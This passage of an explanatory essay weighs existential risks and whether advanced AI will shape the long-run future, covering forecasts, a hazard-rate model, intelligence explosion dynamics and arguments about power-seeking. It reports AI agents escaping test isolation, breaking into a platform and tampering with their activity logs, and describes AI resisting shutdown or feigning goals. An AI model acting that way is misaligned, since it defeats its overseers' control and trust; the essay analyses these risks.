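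By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* trials, we can be about 95 percent confident that its chance per trial is below 3/*n*. For 2,000 centuries, this gives an upper limit of 0.15 percent per century, or 0.0015 percent per year. Other evidence, such as counts of large asteroids, supports lower figures. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes Ord's estimates of about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural hazards together and 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids.

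One objection is that anyone who examines the record will find that humans survived, however large the risk was, because nobody would be here to examine it if they hadn't. This *observation selection effect* makes our survival weaker evidence than it first appears. But some evidence doesn't depend on human survival. Craters on the Moon show how often large objects strike, and fossils show how long other mammal species last, which is typically around a million years. This evidence also suggests that natural risk per century is small.

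### Why human-caused risk is harder to bound

Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/81, or about 3.7 percent, on the yearly chance of a nuclear war large enough to end civilisation. This excludes very little, since at that rate such a war would be more likely than not within 20 years. The rule also treats each year as a repeat of the same trial, although the number of warheads, the countries that own them and the systems that warn of an attack have all changed since 1945. The record for engineered pandemics is even shorter, and the tools for making them improve every year.

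Having survived so far is weak evidence that human-caused risk is low. Someone who has driven through the same red light ten times without a crash can't conclude that it is safe. Even if the chance of a crash were one in five each time, about one in nine such drivers would have avoided one. Survival is even weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to observe it, but this selection effect matters less for smaller disasters. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to remember it, so the fact that no such war has happened since 1945 is some evidence that such wars don't happen every decade.

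Some analysts look at near misses instead. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture slides, lists several with the odds people gave at the time. President Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was one in three. In 2022 US agencies thought there was a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Nobody can check these figures, and the use of one nuclear weapon might not lead to a war that ends civilisation. Governments may have kept other near misses secret.

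Good forecasters disagree enormously about these risks. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate, 1 in 5,000, was four million times the lowest, 1 in 20 billion. The Carnegie researchers then held three workshops, at which 36 experts estimated how likely a crisis was to escalate step by step. Their estimates also varied widely. The researchers attribute this mainly to real disagreement about how wars escalate, which a better survey method wouldn't remove.

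### Ord's estimates and the tournament

The best-known estimates of the risk from each cause come from Ord's *The Precipice* and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI at one in ten and engineered pandemics at one in thirty. These are one person's judgements after years of study. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to "show the right order of magnitude", so the difference between one in thirty and, say, one in fifty shouldn't carry much weight.

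The tournament recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology. They made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The institute offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive written arguments. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, it scored the long-range questions by how accurately each participant predicted the other participants' answers. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years, and "extinction" as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

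The table sets Ord's figures beside the tournament's medians, most of which appear in an account that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts in the field: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
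| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% | – |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – |
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Ord thought an engineered pandemic was about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. The superforecasters debated nuclear war during the tournament, but they gave their pandemic figures in a single survey afterwards, without debate, because the institute's funders worried that a long discussion of engineered diseases would spread dangerous ideas.

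Both groups considered extinction far less likely than catastrophe. Superforecasters thought nuclear extinction was about a fiftieth as likely as nuclear catastrophe. The timing premise depends on the chance of extinction or a collapse without recovery, which neither figure measures exactly. That chance must be at least as high as the extinction figure, but it is probably well below the catastrophe figure, since the survivors of a war that killed 15 percent of humanity would very likely rebuild.

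There are several reasons not to trust these medians too much. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about existential risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts who started dropped out. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when asked for percentages. The experts may be less affected by the format of the question, but nobody tested them in the same way.

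Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, since nobody could embarrass them with the true answer for decades.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked by 2025, and reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. People who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried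 about the long-range risks than people who did badly, so the results so far don't help anyone choose between the superforecasters' 1 percent and the experts' 6 percent.

### What has changed since

These estimates are several years old. Ord finished writing in about 2019, and the tournament's forecasters stopped updating in October 2022. Since then, climate risk has probably fallen, nuclear risk has probably risen, and the evidence on pandemics has been mixed.

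Ord's 2024 talk gives two reasons for more optimism about climate change. The world is no longer heading for the highest emissions that climate scientists had considered. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The drop at the top of the range matters most here, because most of the existential risk came from extreme warming. Climate change is also slow. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* as treating climate breakdown as an extinction risk only in later centuries, after most forecast dates for advanced AI.

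Ord thinks the risk of nuclear war has increased because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a probable new arms race and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. More recent reporting supports him. AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*, from June 2026, reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,187 warheads, slightly fewer than a year earlier. But the institute expects the long decline to reverse, because countries are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster.

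In the largest survey of nuclear specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent, or about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. Ten million deaths is about one person in 800, so the yearly chance of a nuclear war that ended civilisation must be much lower than these figures.

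Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys and converted the answers to yearly rates. The highest is 2.2 percent, from a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack took place, though one such result can't refute a 20 percent forecast. The example does illustrate how easily people quote a high figure for *any* use of nuclear weapons as if it were the risk of civilisation ending. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a set of forecasts made early in the war, gave a 0.35 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022.

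Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, although most experts had expected the first to take at least a couple of years. Ord hopes that cheap genetic sequencing could find a new disease before people notice symptoms, and that cleaner indoor air could slow its spread. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and he expects AI to help more people learn how to make dangerous diseases. The tools for causing pandemics and for preventing them are both improving, and nobody knows which will improve faster.

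The *Lancet* commission gathered 37 experts to compare 17 threats to health up to 2100. Nuclear war and malicious use of AI ranked highest, as Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*. The experts compared the threats by how many years of healthy life each could take away in the best and worst cases. A worst case shows how bad a threat could be, but to calculate what comes first, we need to know how likely each threat is.

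### Converting the estimates to a yearly rate

Excluding AI, Ord's figures imply a background risk of about 7 percent over a hundred years, or slightly less than 0.1 percent a year. The tournament's extinction forecasts, also excluding AI, imply about 0.04 percent a year for experts and 0.01 percent for superforecasters. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, both groups' forecasts imply about 0.1 percent a year, so the risk would still be near 0.1 percent even if every one of those catastrophes ended civilisation for good.

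These conversions are rough because they treat the causes as independent and combine medians from different people. They may also understate the danger before AI arrives. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2040, and expects it to end the threat of nuclear war, could give a low figure for nuclear extinction by 2100 while thinking the next 14 years very dangerous. A cautious reader should therefore also try a rate of 1 percent a year. That is very pessimistic, since it gives civilisation a 37 percent chance of surviving a century.

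### The calculation

Let *a* be the hazard rate for the arrival of advanced AI and *c* the hazard rate for a catastrophe that ends civilisation permanently. Suppose both rates are constant and neither event affects the chance of the other. The chance that neither has happened by year *t* is *e*^(−(*a*+*c*)*t*), where *e* is about 2.718. The chance that AI then arrives in the next short interval is *a* times the length of the interval. Adding this up over all future years gives

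chance that AI comes first = *a* / (*a* + *c*)

A bag of 1,000 marbles can illustrate this result. Suppose 29 are marked "AI", one is marked "catastrophe" and the rest are blank, and each year somebody draws one marble and puts it back. A marked marble will eventually come out, and since 29 of the 30 marked marbles are marked "AI", the chance that the first one drawn is an "AI" marble is 29 in 30, or about 97 percent. The number of blanks affects how long this takes, but not that chance.

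The value of *a* is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of years until the median arrival date. The following examples are only illustrations. A median 24 years away, close to the 2050 date from the expert panel, gives an *a* of about 2.9 percent a year. The chance that AI comes first is then about 97 percent if *c* is 0.1 percent a year, and 74 percent if *c* is 1 percent. With a median only three years away, *a* is about 23 percent, and the chance that AI comes first is 96 percent even if *c* is 1 percent. The last row of this table uses a median 90 years away, close to the researchers' 2116 date for machines that can do every occupation.

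| Median arrival of AI | *c* = 0.01% a year | *c* = 0.1% a year | *c* = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 24 years away | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |
| 90 years away | 99% | 89% | 44% |

AI is less likely than another catastrophe to come first only if *c* is larger than *a*. If the median arrival date for AI is 24 years away, *c* would have to exceed 2.9 percent a year, which implies about an even chance that civilisation ends by 2050. People who expect AI late and catastrophe soon can reasonably reject the timing premise, but anyone who expects AI within ten years would need an extraordinarily high estimate of background risk to reject it.

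### When the rates change or affect each other

A constant *a* implies that AI is as likely to arrive next year as in any later year, provided it has not arrived already, and that people will certainly build it if they survive long enough. Neither assumption is quite right. If AI were instead certain to arrive exactly 24 years from now, and *c* were 1 percent, the chance of surviving until then would be 79 percent. This is slightly better than the 74 percent above, because a constant rate allows for some very late arrivals. The possibility that AI is beyond human ability matters more. Someone who gives that a 20 percent chance would multiply every figure in the table by 0.8, which turns 97 percent into 77.

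A constant *c* fits some dangers better than others. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. Asteroids are an example, since each extra year brings another chance of being hit. A *step risk* is one that humanity runs once, in passing from one condition to another. Engineered pandemics may be partly a step risk, if the danger jumps when some technique becomes cheap enough for small groups to use. Suppose *c* is 0.1 percent a year for the next decade and 1 percent after that. If the median arrival date for AI is 24 years away, the chance that AI comes first is about 80 percent. The jump would matter less if AI were expected sooner, because AI would be more likely to arrive before it.

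The two rates also have common causes. Rivalry between the United States and China might speed up AI development and make war more likely. If the rivalry doubled both *a* and *c*, whichever event came first would come sooner, but the chance that AI comes first would stay the same because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A war over Taiwan, where companies make many of the most advanced chips, could raise *c* and lower *a*, which would weaken the timing premise. Current AI may also make nuclear war more likely by overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis, as Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. In that case, *c* would rise as AI improved, even before advanced AI existed.

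In the tournament, participants who thought AI very dangerous also tended to give high estimates of the risk from pandemics and nuclear war. An advocate who takes the probability of an AI catastrophe from the most worried forecasters should therefore not take *c* from the least worried ones.

A catastrophe from which civilisation recovers should not count towards *c*, but it would delay AI, perhaps by centuries, during which other catastrophes could happen. If recovery took 200 years and *c* stayed at 0.1 percent, civilisation would have an 18 percent chance of ending during those years. A large but survivable war would therefore reduce the chance of ever reaching advanced AI, though by much less than extinction would.

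### How much the timing premise contributes

The chance that AI comes first is closely related to *p*, the first factor in the gain from safety work, *p* × *r* × *d* × *V*. Since *p* is a probability, it can't be more than 1, so the gain can't be more than *r* × *d* × *V*, however likely AI is to come first.

Over the range that most of the estimates support, *p* also makes little difference. Moving from the pessimistic 74 percent to the more usual 97 percent raises the gain by less than a third. A critic would struggle to defeat the argument by pointing to nuclear war. If the median arrival date for AI is 24 years away, *c* would have to be 26 percent a year to reduce *p* to 10 percent, and almost nobody believes it is that high. An advocate also gains little by persuading people that AI will arrive before humanity destroys itself, because a sceptic could grant 74 percent and still deny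 that safety work should come first.

### If people choose not to build it

People might also survive and decide against building advanced AI. Chalmers called outcomes like this motivational defeaters, and they would lower *p* without any disaster.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a detailed proposal for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, potentially for decades. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement would also stop development before AI could automate AI research, so it would probably delay advanced AI too.

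The main limit is on *training compute*, the number of calculations used to create an AI model. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so companies have already done training runs of the size the agreement would ban. Companies could keep using existing models. Because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations, the agreement would also restrict research into those methods.

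Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips, which are expensive and which companies need in large numbers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The proposal needs many countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't make others comply, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers think the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they admit that governments lack the political will for it and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Rapid progress since then has probably made enforcement harder, but it may also have given governments more reason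 to try.

Allowing for a permanent decision not to build AI adds a third rate, *b*, and the chance that AI comes first becomes *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*). If *b* were 1 percent a year, *c* were 0.1 percent a year and the median arrival without a ban were 24 years away, that chance would fall from 97 to 72 percent. Nobody has good evidence for any value of *b*. A permanent ban would also be hard to sustain, because every later generation would have to keep it and a single successful project could end it.

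This kind of fall in *p* is very different from one caused by nuclear war, because humanity would still have a future. It may even be a success for AI safety work, which includes policy. Although a technical researcher whose methods are never needed may feel that the work was wasted, a campaigner who helped bring about the ban has helped remove the danger. The formula is wrong for work on a ban because it treats *p* as unaffected by safety work.

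The 2025 proposal would delay work on AI, so its effect on *p* depends on what else might happen during the delay. If *c* were 0.1 percent a year, civilisation would have a 3 percent chance of ending during a 30-year halt. At 1 percent a year, the chance would be 26 percent.

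## Why the arrival of advanced AI could shape the long-run future

A high chance that advanced AI comes before any other catastrophe matters only if its arrival has large and lasting effects. Premise 3 is that the arrival of advanced AI would largely settle the long-run future. Anyone who accepts it needs reasons to think that the changes would be big and that later generations couldn't undo them.

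Advocates argue that faster AI research and faster technological progress in general would make the changes AI brings large, while loss of human control, concentration of power and lock-in would make them hard to undo.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Companies now use AI for much of their AI research, which has made Good's intelligence explosion a practical question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes AI systems as a research workforce that grows larger and faster with each improvement. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work from inside but also have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share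 of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

Automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, because new ideas also get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists model the contest between these two effects. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. With a fixed number of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. The model then has

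yearly increase in *A* = *k* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

where *k* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If *λ* equals *β*, then *A* grows by the same percentage every year, like money in a savings account. If *λ* is smaller than *β*, growth slows. If *λ* is larger, each doubling comes sooner than the last. With *λ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.5, for example, each doubling takes about 19 percent less time than the one before.

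Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of a related measure, for which values above 1 also mean acceleration. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the true value stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today about 18 months after full automation. These estimates rest on limited data and a simplified model.

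In the standard model, acceleration leads to infinite ability at a definite date. Hardly anyone expects this to happen, and Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, a company has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If the first generation took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. But if no generation could take less than a month, at most 48 would fit, and ability would stay finite, though it could still grow faster than exponentially. Even ten generations that each doubled ability would multiply it about a thousandfold.

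Computing power is another obstacle, because researchers need it to test ideas. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Training time is also an obstacle, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI must produce more research from each chip as well as learn to do more kinds of research. If a company's AI learns new tasks but the company gains no chips or efficiency, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work.

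AI researchers were divided on this in 2023. The median respondent to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans was only 10 percent within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60 percent within 30 years. These answers had barely changed since 2016. The faster progress of 2026 is a reason to raise them. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI research involves a lot of programming, but also judging which ideas are worth months of work.

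### A century of progress in a decade

If AI could do research in every field, technology might advance much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it likely that advanced AI would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold and models become ten times as efficient at using it. At these rates, if AI and humans contributed equally to research, AI would contribute about 24 times as much as humans a year later.

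This growth would have to continue after AI matched human researchers, and the extra research would have to produce new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some slowing as companies run into limits on electricity and chips. They also expect progress to be faster in some fields than in others. A mathematician can work by reasoning alone, but someone testing a drug has to wait to see whether patients recover. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can do research of the highest quality in a field that needs no laboratory, so they are much better evidence that AI could produce a century of progress in a decade in mathematics than in medicine.

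Faster technological progress could affect the long-run future because people's decisions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a far riskier decision.

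AI might also speed up dangers more than defences. Chan and colleagues give the example of an engineered virus, which spreads by itself, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to one person at a time. Still, most hurried mistakes are reversible, and a compressed century would settle the long-run future only if some were permanent, such as the release of a weapon that killed everyone.

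### Loss of human control

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay gives the classic reason to fear that people could lose control of AI. An AI with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping that goal and gaining resources, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. An AI whose only goal was to reduce spam would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't block spam while it was off. It might also pretend to share its makers' goals until it was too powerful for them to stop.

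The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this reasoning but sets it out carefully. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a version by Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than systems with other goals that still look good enough to use.
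4. Some of the systems with other goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion can be much less likely than any single step. If each of the six steps had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 percent.

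The most striking evidence comes from a July 2026 incident described by Chan and colleagues, in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. This shows that capable systems can cooperate to break their makers' rules and try to hide it. But METR, which investigated, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking power over humanity.

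Chan and colleagues also worry that people who leave AI research to AI will lose the skills and opportunities they need to notice problems. A badly trained system could then influence how its successors turn out without anyone noticing.

### Concentration of power

A small group of people might instead keep control of AI and use it to take control of everyone else. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. If AI did their jobs, the dictator would need far fewer people to cooperate. An AI that always did what its owner wanted would remove the risk of people losing control of it, but would increase the risk of its owner using it to seize power.

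For this to happen, one group would have to get ahead in AI, turn its lead into military or political power, and stay ahead. An intelligence explosion would make all of this easier. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were four months behind the best private ones. Today a rival can close that gap fairly quickly. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the present pace. A rival government that saw this coming might threaten war to prevent it.

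However, knowledge of how to build the best systems might spread quickly, and some new technologies might help defenders more than attackers. Historical evidence can't settle the question, because every ruler so far has needed the willing cooperation of large numbers of people.

### Lock-in

*Lock-in* is a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. It has been difficult to achieve because rulers die, their successors disagree and later generations rewrite constitutions. Software, by contrast, doesn't age and can be copied exactly. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an advanced AI would also protect its goals from change, because acquiring new ones would leave its present goals unfulfilled. For the same reason, a parent would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children. People could also cause lock-in, for example by ordering an obedient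 AI to enforce one country's laws forever.

An AI could lock in its goals only if they survived every upgrade and no rival could defeat it. There is little direct evidence about either condition. Companies now replace their models within months, so the goals of any one model don't last. AI that designs its own successors might change this. Ord notes that a single AI with bad goals might deliberately corrupt every later system. But if people can't reliably give a new system the goals they intend, an AI might not be able to either, at least at first. Several powerful AI systems with different goals might also compromise or fight, and the result might match none of their goals.

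### The leverage argument

If lock-in is possible, a future with advanced AI may deserve more attention than its probability alone suggests. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay supports this view by arguing that most of the happiness and suffering that will ever exist may lie in the far future, which nobody can predict in detail. On this argument, people who want to improve the far future should try to influence something that will last and can respond to events as they happen. One example is the US Constitution. Another is the League of Nations, whose founders failed to prevent the Second World War but helped to shape the United Nations.

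The essay calls AI "the ultimate lever", because a superintelligent AI's goals might be more stable than any constitution and might direct events for millions or billions of years. In a future without such an AI, the good that people do now would "dilute" as societies changed or collapsed. AI would also raise the stakes, since it would probably spread through space and use the resources there, potentially creating vast amounts of happiness or suffering.

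Some invented numbers show how strong the argument can be. Suppose a project initially produces the same yearly benefit with or without a goal-preserving AI. Without the AI, the benefit halves every 50 years, so the total over all time equals about 72 years of the full benefit. With the AI, the full benefit lasts a million years. If the AI future has a 1 percent chance, it contributes 10,000 years of full benefit in expectation, while the 99 percent chance of a future without the AI contributes about 71 years. The expected benefit from the AI future is therefore about 140 times as large.

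But it may be much harder to affect an AI's permanent goals than to improve a school system or a law. If the project has only a one in a thousand chance of affecting those goals, the expected benefit in the AI future falls from 10,000 years' worth to 10, and the other future matters more. If the AI lasted a billion years, the AI future would matter more again. So the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows. And someone who has no idea whether a project would make an AI's goals better or worse should expect no benefit from it on average. The essay accepts that human values may not affect an AI's goals at all if researchers can't work out how to instil them.

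The claim that the effects of good work fade without AI also has an exception. Preventing a plague that would have killed everyone makes a permanent difference whether or not anyone ever builds advanced AI. The leverage argument is therefore a better reason to prioritise work on AI over ordinary social reform than over other work to prevent extinction.

### How large an effect forecasters expect

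The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society.

| Level in 2040 | Example | Experts, average | Superforecasters, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards, a technology of the decade (7) | 30% | 34.5% |
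| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture. Among people who also answered in 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Both groups answered before the breakthroughs later in 2026.

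The median expert's answers about artificial general intelligence imply only about a 20 percent chance that it will arrive by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Comparing an average with a median is rough, but some experts seem to think that AI could be as important as agriculture without doing most professional work better than people.

These forecasts support the claim that AI will bring big changes, but they are much weaker evidence that those changes will be permanent. The scale measures the size of an effect, not whether anyone could reverse it, so a controllable AI might rank as high as an uncontrollable one.

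### The case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that AI will improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

- **The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.** Fast growth often stops. A famous model from 1960 implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead.
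- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one, after adjusting for inflation.
- **One slow step can hold up a whole process.** If nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the process would be only ten times as fast.
- **Growth runs into physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
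- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power produced only steady, linear improvement.

Thorstad also thinks Chalmers relies too heavily on his comparison between Turing and an average person. The comparison comes from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. It also confuses intelligence with skill at designing computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed nothing similar. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion assumes computers kept improving at the same rate with roughly constant effort, whereas keeping up the pace of chip improvement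 took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

Evidence from 2026 weakens some of these objections. Estimates for AI research, though uncertain, suggest that AI labour could grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Limits on transistors matter less if most of the improvement comes from software. AI has also solved famous mathematical problems, and recognising this doesn't require showing that it is a thousand times as intelligent as a mathematician.

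The objection about slow steps still stands, because nobody knows how much experiments and long training runs will slow progress. But MacAskill and Moorhouse need only a tenfold speed-up to get a century of progress in a decade. Thorstad mainly objects to the idea that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, and Ord's work gives him some support by showing that the most extreme version of such growth is harder to achieve than the usual models imply. Premise 3 could be true with far less growth.

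Thorstad anticipates this reply and says that a weaker intelligence explosion makes the rest of the argument harder to defend. Slower progress would give rivals time to catch up and regulators time to react. The argument would also have to show that less powerful systems could cause an existential catastrophe, and he notes that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not cause one. If the danger is distant, people also have less reason to work on it today. Recent forecasts have weakened this last point, but the first two still need answers.

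### The case against power-seeking AI

Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help an AI achieve many goals, but denies that this makes the AI likely to seize power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Those who argue that AI threatens humanity have to show that many AI systems would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower everyone, a claim he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*.

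Advocates often point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems, and that modern language models have learned much more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. It refused, saying that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

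Other advocates rely on theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 about agents that choose between possible futures. In a toy example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or enter a room from which it can reach either of two others. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. In four of them, the best state is reached through the room, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown. If the room led to 100 final states, the proportion would be 100 in 101.

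Thorstad's first complaint is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. He also imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. The same argument from the number of states implies that most agents would go to Dreamland. If this is right, engineers can easily make AI safe by adding a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do. AI developers also don't choose values at random, so harmful behaviour isn't likely just because there are more ways to do harm, just as a decent person isn't likely to harm an old lady just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the road.

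These are good objections to the theorems as evidence about real AI systems. The argument from GPT-4o's answers is weaker, because a system can describe the right thing to do and then do something else. The July 2026 incident also shows that advanced agents can break rules on a large scale while pursuing a narrow aim. Advocates' case doesn't depend on most AI systems seeking power, because one might be enough if it had a decisive lead.

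The incident still doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the agents wanted to disempower humanity, and cheating on a test is far from taking over the world. AI researchers seem to share some of Thorstad's doubts. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance.

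### AI as a normal technology

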